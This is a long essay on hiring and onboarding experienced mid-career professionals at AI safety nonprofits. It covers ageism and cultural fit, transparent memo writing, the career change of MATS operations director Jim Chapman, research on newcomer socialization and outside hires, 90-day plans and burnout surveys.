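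An older hire is more likely to have a family and friends elsewhere, so she may avoid some of this, but she may also miss decisions. If the founders settle a question over dinner at a group house, an operations director who went home at six may not hear about it until Monday or later. An organizer of an EA group that tries to attract experienced people said these people find it harder to connect at events because the mood is very young and their interests and lifestyles differ. The dinners can continue, but whoever makes a decision at one should write it down for the people who weren't invited.

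Friends outside the field can also tell people when their reasoning no longer makes sense to anyone else. The resident valued them for this after noticing that a summer at Constellation had changed which career choices seemed reasonable.

### Ageism, politics and other older people's accounts

In his reply to gergo, Geoffrey Miller complained of ageism, saying that many young people assume older ones are closed-minded, unable to learn, bad-tempered and hard to work with. He also said that, in his experience, showing "value alignment" in EA organizations and AI safety groups involves signaling left-leaning politics, atheism and globalism, which have no logical connection to AI safety. He thought younger people hardly noticed these values because everyone around them shared them.

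Patrick Gruban, at 50, couldn't relate to the first charge and had found people receptive to his ideas when he was open to theirs. He partly agreed about politics, writing that EA as a whole leans left but that he felt AI safety nonprofits did so less than other nonprofits. He had sometimes been uncomfortable as the only person in the room with different views, and it took him a while to realize that this didn't mean he was unwelcome. He also said that organizations unaware of their own biases sometimes hire people very similar to their founders, or can't integrate experienced professionals.

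These accounts are closer than they first appear. Miller, then 57, had earlier called the ageism fairly common but perhaps only mild to moderate, and Gruban describes some of the same problems in gentler terms. The two men also differ in politics, job and temperament, which could have led them to experience the same community very differently. Neither account shows how common the bias is.

Other older participants describe varied experiences, but their accounts are no better a basis for an estimate. Denis, a senior professional, told gergo about an interviewer who turned him down after an hour, explained which skills he lacked, and then arranged another call to discuss where he might fit. Denis thought such kindness was the norm in EA, while gergo thought it happened in a minority of cases. A woman in her fifties, three months into her search for an AI safety job, was happy to be a student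 again. Lynch, who was near the end of her career and had been reading the forum for about a month, was less happy. She had questioned in introductory discussions how the movement chooses between ways of fighting malaria, and had got no explanation. She half-jokingly proposed a group called "EA for Oldies."

The organizer who wanted more experienced people in EA reported that many such people felt their experience counted for little in what was often a contest over who had read what. A misunderstanding may explain some of this. In the discussion where Miller gave his age, another participant observed that people in the movement look for explicit arguments they can easily follow, and forget how hard it can be to follow someone with far more expertise. Miller said that when these exchanges go wrong, the younger person dismisses an unfamiliar argument as incoherent, and the older one, exasperated,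 falls back on "trust my authority," which sounds domineering.

### Inward-looking or worse

The Constellation resident worried about how the community looks to experienced people from ordinary workplaces, and thought they might find parts of it exciting and other parts "a tad cult-ish." Social networks overlap, and people use the same shorthand and copy one another's mannerisms. One colleague was bothered to find that he had picked up the gestures and speaking rhythm of people around him so noticeably that someone else could tell who had influenced him.

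The AI safety community is called a cult often enough that the charge needs an answer, though people copy their friends everywhere and a bank also has its own vocabulary and style of dress. The fullest account concerns a neighboring group, the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better and shares many members with AI safety. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan interviewed ten people connected with that community's most troubled groups. Brennan, who is also a rationalist, calls the community as a whole "remarkably functional" but counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some of these did no harm, but others left members traumatized, and investigators have linked six violent deaths to one of them.

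In Brennan's account, groups tended to stay healthy when they worked on things outside themselves, such as learning to program or writing papers for publication, while dysfunctional groups spent many hours discussing human psychology and each other's motives. By that standard, a nonprofit that has to publish reports and pass an audit is at fairly low risk. A newcomer should worry much more about a five-hour meeting on colleagues' hidden motives than about jargon such as "crux." One of Brennan's sources said that people can have very different experiences of the same organization, depending partly on whether they feel secure enough to object or leave, so an experienced hire who could return to her old profession is in a better position than most.

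gergo concedes that the community is inward-looking in some ways, but defends organizations that want staff to share their values. He means basic matters, such as whether someone worries about catastrophic risks, and not agreement on every topic, which he says staff don't have anyway. He also advises against faking a level of concern about AI, because people don't do well where they can't be honest.

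Shared goals make trust easier. An executive director will hand over the budget more readily to someone who wants the organization to succeed for the same reasons, and a team of twelve can't check everything that everyone does. This is a reason to prefer people who share the mission, but not to prefer people who share the founders' politics, slang or friends. Those similarities can even be a hazard, because they make a person feel trustworthy before anyone has seen their work.

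### One memo for two audiences

Reasoning transparency is probably the most useful of these norms for an experienced hire to learn. Muehlhauser's 2017 guide for Open Philanthropy recommends that writers open with a summary, show which considerations matter most, and indicate how confident they are in their main claims and what supports those claims. Besides studies, the support can include "a general intuition you have about how the world works" or a vague impression from talking to experts, provided that the writer labels it as such. This offers a way to resolve the quarrel Miller described, since twenty years' experience can count as evidence if the hire explains what it consists of.

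Suppose a ministry invites the nonprofit to train some of its officials. The operations director might write this to her executive director:

> I recommend that we accept the ministry's invitation to train 40 officials on AI incidents in March, and that we confirm by Friday. The training will strengthen our relationship with an important partner and establish us as a trusted source of expertise. It builds on our existing research, and the $18,000 cost is within budget. Similar events have gone well.

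It is clear and short, and would have been fine at the hospital. With reasoning transparency, it might become:

> I think we should train the 40 officials in March. It would cost $18,000 and take about six weeks of researchers' time, which would delay our incident report by a month. I'm about 70% confident that it's worth it. The main reason is that the ministry starts drafting its incident-reporting rules in May, and I'd guess there's a 60% chance that nobody else will train the drafters before then. The $18,000 is based on two quotes, and the six weeks is the researchers' own guess. At the hospital group I ran about 20 trainings on new reporting rules, and they helped most when the people who wrote the forms attended. I haven't looked for research on this. I'd change my mind and finish the report instead if fewer than ten of the 40 work on the rules. I'll ask the ministry on Tuesday.

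The second memo includes the main drawback, the delayed report, which the first didn't mention. The executive director can also disagree with a specific claim. He may know that another institute is already planning a course for the same officials, in which case the 60% is far too high. A phone call on Tuesday may settle the question, so nobody needs to debate whether the ministry is "an important partner." The rewrite uses several of the ideas in the glossary but none of the terms.

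Writing this way takes longer. Muehlhauser describes a GiveWell charity review with 125 endnotes as an extreme that is probably not worth the effort for most analysts. An extra half hour of writing might be worthwhile for an $18,000 decision.

Forwarding the second memo to the ministry would be a mistake, because officials would learn that the nonprofit nearly refused and would rather not bother if the wrong people come. Open Philanthropy found that being open about its own thinking usually meant writing about other organizations too, and that everything it published could help or hurt its brand. The risk is more direct with a company, since a supplier who reads "I'm 90% sure we'd pay up to $20,000" will charge $20,000.

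Officials and politicians also read differently from colleagues. The best evidence here comes from Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a campaign group that asks politicians to support regulation of the most powerful AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) advises replacing jargon with plain explanations and giving politicians points they can repeat in their own words. She found it better to open with a statement on extinction risk signed by Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies than to make the claim on her own authority. Colleagues at an AI safety organization would immediately want to know the signatories' reasons. About a third of the lawmakers she met publicly backed the campaign, though no comparison group heard a different pitch.

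Some habits of reasoning transparency carry over to briefing politicians. After 140 introductory briefings, García Martínez still recommends telling them how certain a claim is and admitting when a subject is outside one's expertise (*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, 2026). She also warns against changing the message to please different audiences. But she learned to offer a clear next step early, something the conventional memo did well, after a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do.

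So the operations director can take the facts from her second memo and write to the ministry in the style of her first:

> We would be glad to train 40 of your colleagues on AI incidents in March. The day would cover how incidents come to light, what companies report now, and which questions nobody can answer yet. It would be most useful to the people drafting the new reporting rules. How many of them could attend? If you can tell us by Thursday, we will confirm on Friday.

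The letter states the limits of the evidence and includes the question on which her recommendation depends, but leaves out the internal debate. She can also teach her colleagues some manners from her old job. García Martínez once winced when a colleague let a member of parliament queue to buy him a coffee, because the meeting was short and already late. The colleague later explained that people who rush through their talking points seem to want only a signature. In an organization that prides itself on saving time, an experienced hire may be the person who knows when such courtesies are worth the delay.

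## The first months: practices that help experienced hires contribute

A new operations director can pick up most of the vocabulary by asking. She needs more time to learn how decisions get made, get to know people and show colleagues what she is good at. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety organizations have begun to help by running reading and discussion groups, sending staff to conferences and mentoring them more. It doesn't name the organizations or give any results.

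Nobody seems to have tested an onboarding practice in AI safety organizations. The evidence consists of a few cases, some proposals from forum discussions, and a lot of research on other workplaces, where most of the newcomers studied were in their twenties.

### How Jim Chapman learned the field

Jim Chapman has given the fullest public account by an experienced person who got a senior operations job. In 2023 he was 57, helped run an urban planning consultancy and could have retired within a year. He had last applied for a job in 1994. Conversations with his son in 2022 had made him worried about AI.

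By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on changing careers, talked one-to-one with about 140 people and applied for 21 jobs (24 by his later count), but had received no offers. In the first four months of 2025 he made 27 more applications and spent 27 hours on seven work tests. On June 3, 2025, after 50 rejections, he became operations director of MATS, the research fellowship.

He recorded how he spent the 740 hours:

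| Activity | Share of time | Hours (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | 17% | 126 |
| Courses | 16% | 118 |
| Career coaching | 11% | 81 |
| Conferences | 9% | 67 |
| One-to-one conversations | 9% | 67 |
| Video lectures and papers | 6% | 44 |
| Job applications | 11% | 81 |
| Contract work | 11% | 81 |
| A program for people starting AI safety organizations | 10% | 74 |

Chapman says he already had the core skills he offered MATS before he thought of changing careers, and hadn't substantially improved them since. He had learned the field's language and history, and what its organizations do. He had also gained three references from people in AI safety and EA, and gave MATS only one from his planning career. MATS's two directors knew, or knew of, every group he had recently worked with.

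The first six rows of the table add up to about 500 hours, or twelve and a half weeks of full-time work. An employer who hired Chapman in 2023 could perhaps have taught him as much in a few months, and more cheaply for him. But he was exploring a whole field to find a place in it, while someone who already has a job mostly needs to understand one organization.

He describes how he got the job but writes very little about doing it. His MATS staff biography, *Jim Chapman*, adds only that he leads the team that builds and maintains the infrastructure its researchers rely on. So his case shows one way to acquire context, but not how much of it he needed at work. It is also a success story, and people who gave up after 50 rejections rarely publish how many hours they spent.

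### A paid project first

An organization and an experienced newcomer can try each other out on a defined piece of work. Mark Aiken proposed this in reply to Marais, and his examples included a communications strategy and a bank of test scenarios for recruitment. The organization would get something useful, and the newcomer would have finished work to show. gergo lists small contracts, often arranged after a meeting at a conference, among the usual ways people get permanent jobs. Neither gives figures on how often this works.

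Chapman's experience gives the idea some support. In 2024 he applied to be head of operations at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, and didn't get the job. Months later the Centre asked him to draw up its first operations budget, and someone there became one of his references. The project ended up helping him at a different employer.

A budget is a good first project because writing one requires asking every team what it plans to do. Reviewing contract templates is as easy to define, but a lawyer can do it alone and learn very little about the organization.

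The work should be paid. Chapman spent six months as the unpaid, part-time chief operating officer of Cadenza Labs, a small group that studies how to detect dishonesty in language models. He could do that because he had savings, a supportive family and a reduced workload at his job, and he describes himself as very privileged. Marais spent six months on volunteer projects for two organizations while treating her paid work as a side project. When she wrote about it, she had promising leads but no contract. She also reports hearing "whispers of exploitation" but gives no details.

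Karen Maria Alston, who was attempting a similar move, asked in the same discussion whether the field selects people who can afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of her mentors was leaving because she needed an income. Employers who use unpaid work as a trial will miss people in that position.

Trial projects also have limits. A good budget doesn't show whether its author can manage four people, and a hospital director with a full-time job may not have the time or her employer's permission to take on outside work. For her, the first months of a permanent job have to serve as the trial.

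### Reading groups and conferences

Chapman took three courses with weekly discussions, two on AI safety and one on reducing severe suffering. He always did the reading because he didn't want to let his group down, and he could tell whether he had understood it by explaining it to others. He read only about twelve papers in the whole period, which suggests that an operations hire can leave most of the technical literature to the researchers.

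A workplace reading group can use better material than a public course can. A new director would learn more about her job from the organization's latest strategy document and a rejected grant proposal than from another introduction to AI risk. Colleagues who disagree should also attend to defend their views. Chris Leong has warned about newcomers who reduce each view to a few bullet points, which is harder to do when someone who holds the view is in the room.

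Chapman went to four conferences and spoke to every operations person he could find. By the fourth, people were telling him about jobs before they were advertised. Someone who already has a job needs different meetings, mainly with funders and people who run operations at similar organizations. Arranging five or six of these in advance would help.

A visit to another office might be nearly as useful. After a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, Chapman stayed a week to work alongside the Cadenza team in two shared offices. MATS turned out to operate in both, and having worked there helped him imagine himself in the job.

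### A mentor and a younger partner

Most of the evidence for mentoring comes from outside AI safety. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (Bauer, Bodner and colleagues, 2007) combined 70 samples of new employees. In its model, newcomers settle in when they understand their role, feel able to do the job and feel accepted by colleagues. Good onboarding and the newcomer's own questions help with all three, which in turn improves performance and makes people more likely to stay. The data generally supported the model.

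Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, repeated the exercise with 183 samples. Many of the correlations were similar to the earlier ones, but these five were larger:

| Relationship | 2007 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information and feeling accepted | .16 | .25 |
| Seeking information and understanding the role | .17 | .23 |
| Seeking information and feeling able to do the job | .14 | .19 |
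| Feeling accepted and job satisfaction | .33 | .42 |
| Feeling accepted and job performance | .21 | .35 |

The 2025 review also covers mentoring and support from colleagues, which the earlier one left out. These correlated with the signs of settling in at .22 to .38. They stayed important when the researchers considered them together with personality, formal onboarding and several other factors, and Bauer and colleagues call them arguably the most important influence. Undermining by managers or colleagues correlated more strongly, and negatively, at −.39 to −.50, though few studies had measured it. A colleague who jokes in meetings about the new director's ignorance of AI could therefore undo much of the benefit of mentoring.

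Formal structure mattered less in some respects. Newcomers' feeling of being able to do the work correlated only .10 with being trained in groups away from the job, compared with .29 for having experienced role models and being shown that they were valued as they were. This suits an organization that hires one director at a time, since it couldn't run a group program anyway.

Mentoring was more closely related to newcomers' understanding of their role in individualistic countries such as the United States (.38) than in more collectivist countries such as China (.17). Newcomers' own information seeking was less closely related to it in individualistic countries (.18) than in more collectivist ones (.32). An American nonprofit that expects a new director to learn by asking around may be relying on the weaker of the two approaches.

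Most of these findings are correlations, and some of the link could be reversed, since people who are easy to like or who quickly do well probably attract more help. The samples were also young, with an average age of 28.4 and a standard deviation of 4.8 years between samples, so very few samples can have averaged over 40. In the combined analysis, age and work experience were unrelated to how well people settled in, but the data included so few older newcomers that this result is weak evidence about a woman of 52.

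Mentoring might matter less for an experienced hire because she has started new jobs before. But it might matter more because she could easily feel like an outsider among colleagues in their twenties, even if she already knows how to run a budget and is probably confident in the work.

A new hire's mentor should be someone other than her manager, so that she can ask questions she would be embarrassed to ask the manager. The mentor should also have been there long enough to remember why things are as they are. In the first of the 2026 interview studies, one participant described a six-year-old organization with no record of how it had made its decisions. The participant had to reconstruct its history by tracking down former employees one by one.

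gergo would also like experienced newcomers to team up with young people who know the field well but lack the experience to raise money for ambitious projects. The nearest thing he knew of was Agile for Good, a program that connects younger people in EA and AI safety with experienced consultants. He had in mind people starting projects together, but the same exchange could work inside an organization. A 26-year-old researcher could explain over lunch why two colleagues disagree about timelines, and the operations director could show him how to cost his next project.

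Chapman's work with Cadenza Labs was a partnership of this kind. He met its researchers through the program for people starting organizations, then worked with them every week on funding proposals. He learned how the field's funding works and what a research start-up needs from operations, and the researchers got help from someone with decades of management experience.

The younger partner shouldn't report to the new director. Someone whose pay she sets may not tell her that she misunderstood the whole meeting.

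### An early task in the hire's own field

The senior professional who joined with no background in AI safety and learned enough within weeks had been hired to deal with outside institutions. The job itself may explain much of this quick learning. The hire could presumably do the work well from the first day, and each meeting would have taught them more about what their own organization wanted. The interview study doesn't mention who taught this person or how, so it is unclear whether good onboarding also helped.

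The best early tasks use something the hire already does well and give them a reason to talk to people. John Teichman, another experienced career changer, worked on technology projects at Intel and Microsoft for decades before deciding in 2023 to move into AI safety, according to his MATS staff biography. His 23 interviews with employers and funders for MATS were probably a fast way to learn the field, whether or not MATS intended that.

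An early success also gives colleagues a reason to value the newcomer. The only experiment here that bears on this is Cable, Gino and Staats (2013), in *Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best?*, which took place at call centers run by Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company. It followed 605 new employees, in three groups:

- In the strengths group, 96 people spent an hour of their first day on what they were like at their best. They wrote about a time when they had acted as they were "born to act," thought about how to repeat it in the new job, and introduced themselves to their group on that basis. They also got a sweatshirt and a badge with their own name.
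- In the company-pride group, 101 people spent the hour hearing about Wipro's values and achievements and discussing what made them proud to join. Their sweatshirts and badges had the company's name.
- The other 408 had the usual introduction, which focused on skills.

About seven months after the experiment began, roughly 40% of the strengths group had left, compared with 51% of the company-pride group and 59% of the group given the usual introduction. After adjusting for age, experience and other differences, Cable and colleagues estimated that people given the usual introduction were leaving at just over twice the rate of the strengths group. Among the 97 employees with customer ratings, the strengths group scored about ten points out of 100 higher than the usual-introduction group, but not clearly higher than the company-pride group.

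These are large effects for one hour, but the researchers assigned new employees to groups in whole batches, so a good trainer or a friendly batch could have influenced the results.

Another reason for care is that Gino has since faced accusations, which she denies, of falsifying data in other papers. In Many Co-Authors (2023), a project in which her co-authors report who handled the data in their joint work, Cable and Staats both say she wasn't involved in collecting the call-center data. Staats led that work, and Cable wrote in 2023 that they still had the data and had reproduced the results, but couldn't publish the data because of an agreement with the company. Gino led a second study, a laboratory experiment with students, and her co-authors don't have its data. It seems best to rely only on the call-center results.

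However, the workers in the experiment were in a very different position from senior hires in AI safety. They were 24 on average and had about four and a half months of work experience before they joined. Indian call centers commonly lost 50–70% of their staff each year, and workers often had to adopt a Western accent and manner, so a chance to be themselves may have meant more to them than it would to a director.

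The idea could still suit experienced hires, whose colleagues often can't tell what their credentials mean. A 52-year-old might find a "personal highlights reel" silly, but she could tell the team about two difficult problems she solved at the hospital and what she can help them with. However, the study of insurance employees found that experience in the same occupation brought unhelpful habits along with knowledge, and praising someone's past methods may encourage both. It would be sensible to also ask her which of her methods she doubts will work in a team of 25.

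### Teaching colleagues

Experienced hires also know things their colleagues need to learn. One participant in the first interview study ran informal sessions on professional practice outside AI safety, including how to manage people, write standard procedures and measure an organization's health. The participant described a lot of friction but saw great potential value. The study doesn't explain what the friction was about, and there is no report from anyone who attended.

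Some young organizations seem to need help with operations and management. Another participant worked with operations staff who had no background in operations and approached decisions as researchers would, so they needed extra training and corrections to their work. In another case, researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty and were using outside courses and AI tools to learn how to lead people. People in that position might welcome help from a colleague who has managed staff for twenty years.

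Colleagues are more likely to welcome a session on a problem they already complain about, such as how to tell someone their work isn't good enough, than a talk on how proper organizations do things. If they have just been told that their procedures are unprofessional, they will look for reasons why the hospital's wouldn't work in their organization, and in this community they will probably find some good ones. In the session, two managers could bring real cases with the names removed, and the new director could explain what she would do and where she has got it wrong before.

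It also helps if an experienced hire fixes an existing problem before introducing new procedures. 80,000 Hours points out that even the best systems work only if staff use them, and people are more willing to try a new procedure from someone who got their expenses paid on time.

### Ninety days for an operations director

The plan below is for the 52-year-old from the hospital group, who is joining a 25-person research nonprofit that expects to double in size within a year. She and the executive director have already agreed on who decides what.

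| | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She learns** | How each project is supposed to reduce the risk from AI; when each grant ends; what annoys staff most | Why colleagues disagree about strategy; how two similar organizations run their operations | What would break first if the staff doubled; which hospital habits help here |
| **She delivers** | A monthly cash forecast; a list of legal and tax deadlines; expenses repaid within a week | A hiring process for two researchers; a short record of the main past decisions and the reasons for them | A costed plan for growing to 50 people; one session for new managers |
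| **She leaves unchanged** | Everything else, unless it is illegal or could lose a lot of money | How researchers choose and run their projects | Frequent check-ins and rough drafts, even if she dislikes them |
| **The organization owes her** | Access to the accounts and board papers; a mentor and a younger partner; four paid hours a week for learning | A seat in strategy and funder meetings; a conference or two office visits | An answer on her plan within a week; managers who turn up to the session |

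The expenses are included because everyone will notice them. The forecast is more important, but only the executive director and the board will probably read it. The record of past decisions suits a newcomer, who has to ask why things are as they are anyway and can write down the answers for the next person.

The third row is probably the hardest for her to follow. In her first week she may see five things she would never have allowed at the hospital. Approving large payments by chat message has to stop immediately. Meetings without an agenda can wait, because she can't yet tell whether they are a mistake or whether the real discussion has already happened in a shared document. She can keep a list of the things that can wait and go through it with her mentor after a month. By then some of them will seem less strange, and she will be better able to argue for changing the rest.

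The plan may take less staff time than busy colleagues expect. If the executive director, the mentor and the younger partner each give her an hour a week for thirteen weeks, they will spend 39 hours in total, or about $3,000 at $75 an hour. She will spend four hours a week herself, or 52 in total. That is about a tenth of the time Chapman spent on learning, though she will also learn from every meeting she attends. The executive director is the most likely to cancel when a deadline comes up, so he should schedule all thirteen of his meetings before she starts.

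## Judging whether the hire is working and what to do if it is not

Suppose that after four months, the operations director's new hiring process hasn't filled either of the two researcher positions. She wants another reference for each finalist, the research leads have stopped answering her messages, and the executive director wonders whether hiring her was a mistake.

The delay could have at least five causes. She may not know that good candidates in this field often have several offers within days (missing context). She may be bad at recruitment, which another department handled for her at the hospital (missing skill). The research leads may think they run the process (a badly defined role). She and the executive director may have stopped listening to each other. Or she may still believe the organization shouldn't hire anyone until it has a second funder, and so be in no hurry.

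When a hire struggles, an AI safety manager will probably suspect a lack of context first, because the field already explains outsiders' difficulties that way. The checks below are mostly common sense, and nobody appears to have tested them in AI safety organizations.

| Cause | Sign | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing context** | Her work is sound but relies on a wrong assumption about the field | Give her the missing fact and look at how she handles the next similar task | A briefing, a better mentor, or a seat in the right meetings |
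| **Missing skill** | The same mistakes continue after an explanation, even in work that any employer would need | Ask someone from her profession to review two pieces of work | Training, outside help with that part of the job, or a narrower role |
| **Badly defined role** | Colleagues make decisions that are hers and bring her ones that aren't | Ask her, her manager and two colleagues to write down separately what she should achieve this quarter | Rewrite the role and tell everyone |
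| **Poor relationship with the manager** | She works well with other people, and her ideas do better when someone else presents them | Ask a board member to sit in on two of their meetings | Agree to change specific habits, then try another manager |
| **Disagreement about strategy** | She can explain the organization's plan accurately and still thinks it is wrong | Ask each of them to state the other's view until the other accepts the description | A decision that she is willing to carry out, or a separation |

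Checking the role first makes sense because it takes an afternoon. If the four lists differ, it is too early to judge her skill, because people had not agreed on what she should be doing.

Missing context and disagreement about strategy are probably the hardest to tell apart. It is comfortable for a manager to believe that a hire who disagrees with him doesn't understand yet. If she can explain why he thinks the next two years matter more than the following ten, and still wouldn't spend the reserves, she understands his strategy and disagrees with it, and another reading list won't change that.

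One problem can also cause another. For example, if colleagues leave a director out of meetings, she will soon lack context, and she needs to be included in those meetings more than she needs training.

### How long outside hires take

Even a good hire can look disappointing for a long time. *Paying More to Get Less* (Bidwell, 2011) compared people hired from outside with people promoted into similar jobs at the American investment banking arm of a financial services company. The study used personnel records from 2003 to 2009, which covered 5,260 people in 7,129 spells in a job, including traders, lawyers and administrators.

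The outside hires had more experience and education than the promoted workers, and the bank initially paid them about 18% more. But they received lower performance ratings for the first two years, after which the two groups' ratings converged. Individual hires improved over time, so the convergence didn't come only from weak ones leaving. At any given time, though, an outside hire was about 61% more likely than a promoted worker to lose the job, and 21% more likely to resign.

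The bank rated competence (whether people had the skills for the job) separately from contribution (whether they met their targets). By the study's coefficients, promoted workers starting a job had about 1.4 times outside hires' odds of a better competence rating and about 2.4 times their odds of a better contribution rating. The larger gap in contribution fits Bidwell's explanation that the outside hires mostly lacked knowledge of the firm, and it is a reason to check for missing context before deciding that someone can't do the job.

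Bidwell found the same combination of higher pay and lower ratings at another investment bank and at a publishing company. The study isn't an experiment, so the lower ratings may partly reflect teams that were already in trouble when they recruited from outside. He controlled for job type and for hiring and turnover in each group, which partly addresses this.

Early on, hires referred by an employee did better than other outside hires on one of the three performance measures, but they did no better on any of them than hires who had applied unsolicited.

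Stock analysts make an interesting comparison because they usually keep the same city, industry and clients when they change employers. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. All had appeared in a trade magazine's annual ranking of the industry's best. In the year after a move, 46% did poorly, and performance fell by about 20% on average. About 36% left the new firm within three years.

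*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) reports that the overall decline in performance lasted at least five years and was largest among analysts who moved alone or to a firm with lesser capabilities. Those who moved between equivalent firms did worse for only two years. Analysts who moved to a better firm, or brought teammates with them, had no significant decline.

People selected for a study at their peak often do worse later, whether or not they change jobs. That alone doesn't explain why some moves hurt performance much more than others, although better firms may have chosen analysts who were still improving. The ranking also came from a poll of investors, so it partly reflected how well a bank's sales staff promoted its analysts.

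One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill would have found in under an hour. A hospital director who joins a team of 25 may similarly discover how much of her old performance depended on support she no longer has. She comes alone, and her new employer has no legal department or payroll office.

Her adjustment could take longer than a banker's, because she is changing industry as well as employer. At the bank Bidwell studied, even insiders who changed rank and unit in the same year did little better than outside hires. But a nonprofit of 25 people has far fewer colleagues and procedures to learn about than a bank.

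The comparison group also differs, because Bidwell compared outside hires with insiders who could do the same job, and a young nonprofit may have no such insider. Its new director could be the best person available from her first week, even if she will keep improving for two years.

### When both sides contribute

According to Groysberg and colleagues, some of the star analysts' difficulties came from coworkers who resented them and their pay, avoided them and withheld information. But the analysts were also slow to change methods that had worked before. Many became more flexible only when their performance was already slipping, and by then they had a reputation that was hard to lose.

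An experienced hire's expertise can go unused in a similar way. A nonprofit may hire a director for her financial judgment and then fill her days with visas and room bookings, because those are urgent. She may make this worse by waiting for people to consult her, as they had to at the hospital. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make ‘Star’ Hires Pay Off* warns managers never to assume that collaboration will "just happen," because the best employees are usually too busy. If neither she nor her manager can name a decision in the past month that her experience changed, they should choose one in the coming month where it could help.

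Colleagues may also ignore good advice because of who gives it. They might dismiss a warning about cash from a former hospital administrator, then accept the same warning from a researcher a month later. The executive director can ask himself whether he would have listened if a research lead had made the same point. The administrator can help by giving the reason first ("we run out of money in June") and not mentioning the hospital.

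Sometimes the colleagues are right to resist. Suppose she introduces the hospital's rule that three people must sign for every purchase. If the team makes 60 purchases a month and each signature takes ten minutes, the rule uses 30 hours of staff time a month, or $2,250 at $75 an hour. If she applies it only to the five purchases above $2,000, it takes two and a half hours and still covers the payments most likely to do serious damage. She may never have had to calculate this before, because the hospital already had the rule when she started there.

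When a hire has a senior title without authority, the employer is mostly at fault. The usual sign is that staff who don't like her answer go to the founder and get a different one. The founder has to send them back to her, even when he would have decided differently. Otherwise the division of decisions the two of them wrote down in her first week will have little effect, and he will end up reviewing her on results she couldn't control.

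### What to judge at 30, 90 and 180 days

The finance studies don't supply a timetable for a small nonprofit, but they do suggest leaving some judgments until later:

| | Fair to judge | Too early to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Day 30** | Whether she keeps promises, asks questions and treats people well; whether the organization has given her the access and help it promised | Her speed; her views on strategy |
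| **Day 90** | Work that her old job also required, such as a cash forecast; whether she uses corrections | Results that depend on knowing the field well |
| **Day 180** | Whether colleagues use what she has built; whether she makes sound decisions without a briefing; whether the problems from day 90 have shrunk | Whether her plan for doubling the staff was right |

A made-up example shows why an early verdict is risky. Suppose 70 of 100 experienced hires would eventually do well. At day 30, half of those 70 seem to be struggling, and so do 80% of the other 30. If an employer dismissed everyone who seemed to be struggling, 35 of the 59 people dismissed would have done well.

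Suppose that by day 180 only 15% of the good hires still look weak, compared with 75% of the others. About 33 people then seem to be struggling, and about a third of them would have done well, so the employer still makes mistakes, but far fewer. With different numbers, the best date would change, so it also helps to compare each person's work at day 180 with similar work at day 90.

If the hire bullies staff, hides a loss or can't read a balance sheet, the executive director should act immediately rather than wait for a review date.

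He also needs something to measure. In the first of the 2026 interview studies, a participant who was used to revenue and product figures found no equivalent in their new job. Without such measures, a review can easily become a discussion of how well someone fits in, which puts a 52-year-old among people in their twenties at a disadvantage. Two or three modest measures are enough to start, such as how long staff wait for expenses and how close the cash forecast came to the actual balance.

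### Why honest feedback is scarce

Reviews also depend on people saying what they think, which can hurt their careers in a small field. The person who hears a complaint may later write a reference for the employee who made it, or know the people at the next three organizations where she might apply. The interviewee in the second study who held back feedback for this reason was still looking for a job. An employee who has spent a year on a career change might risk even more by speaking up.

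Managers also have reasons to hold back criticism. For example, a director whom a founder criticizes today might work for a partner organization next year. Seven of the people trying to enter the field said the lack of feedback was one of the biggest things it could improve, and the feedback employers gave was sometimes too cautious to be clear.

The same study raises the question of whether an intermediary could collect candidates' feedback and return it to organizations in aggregate. One interviewee said that some other industries use an "applicant buddy" outside the hiring process, who passes comments between the applicant and the employer. Both ideas concern applicants, but an intermediary could also interview employees.

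For employees, the main difficulty is staying anonymous when there are so few of them. If an organization has one operations director, a report that "a senior operations hire finds the founder indecisive" isn't anonymous. Pooling responses from several employers solves this but makes the feedback less useful to each founder. Suppose 20 organizations each take on one experienced hire a year and half of the hires respond. The intermediary could report that six of the ten never learned which decisions were theirs to make. Funders and program designers would find that valuable, but each founder could assume that the six worked somewhere else.

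The intermediary would also have to be independent. A recruiter who depends on employers for business has a reason to soften the message, and staff may not speak freely to anyone connected with a funder. Serious allegations need a different route, because averaged feedback leaves out the details needed to investigate them.

An intermediary therefore seems worth trying as a way to find patterns across the field, but it won't repair a particular working relationship. To do that, the organization could separate references from feedback. A board member could agree with the hire, early in the process, on what her reference will cover, then send it, and only afterward ask for her frank opinion of the organization.

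Employers could also share how many of their experienced hires are still there after a year, which doesn't require anyone to complain. The resident at Constellation pointed out that programs can easily count placements but find it harder to see whether someone ended up in a badly managed job and left within six months.

### When the problem is exhaustion

A hire who was doing well and then starts missing deadlines in the fifth month may simply be worn out. In the 2026 survey of people in high-impact causes, 59% reported burnout, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, and 52% said that psychological challenges at least moderately hurt their effectiveness.

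Spencer Greenberg, whose team at Clearer Thinking ran the survey, told 80,000 Hours that 60 to 110 people answered, depending on the question. The episode summary, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, puts the total at about 80. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the 45% figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The survey respondents weren't a random sample. Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation on the EA Forum to a survey about "psychological challenges," and people who had experienced such challenges were probably more likely to respond. It also invited people in fields such as climate change and global health, and people who no longer did this kind of work. Greenberg noted that burnout can mean different things to different people.

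The survey's published results also don't separate out experienced hires. Respondents were typically between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years, a description that would also fit a 44-year-old who had come from a bank the year before.

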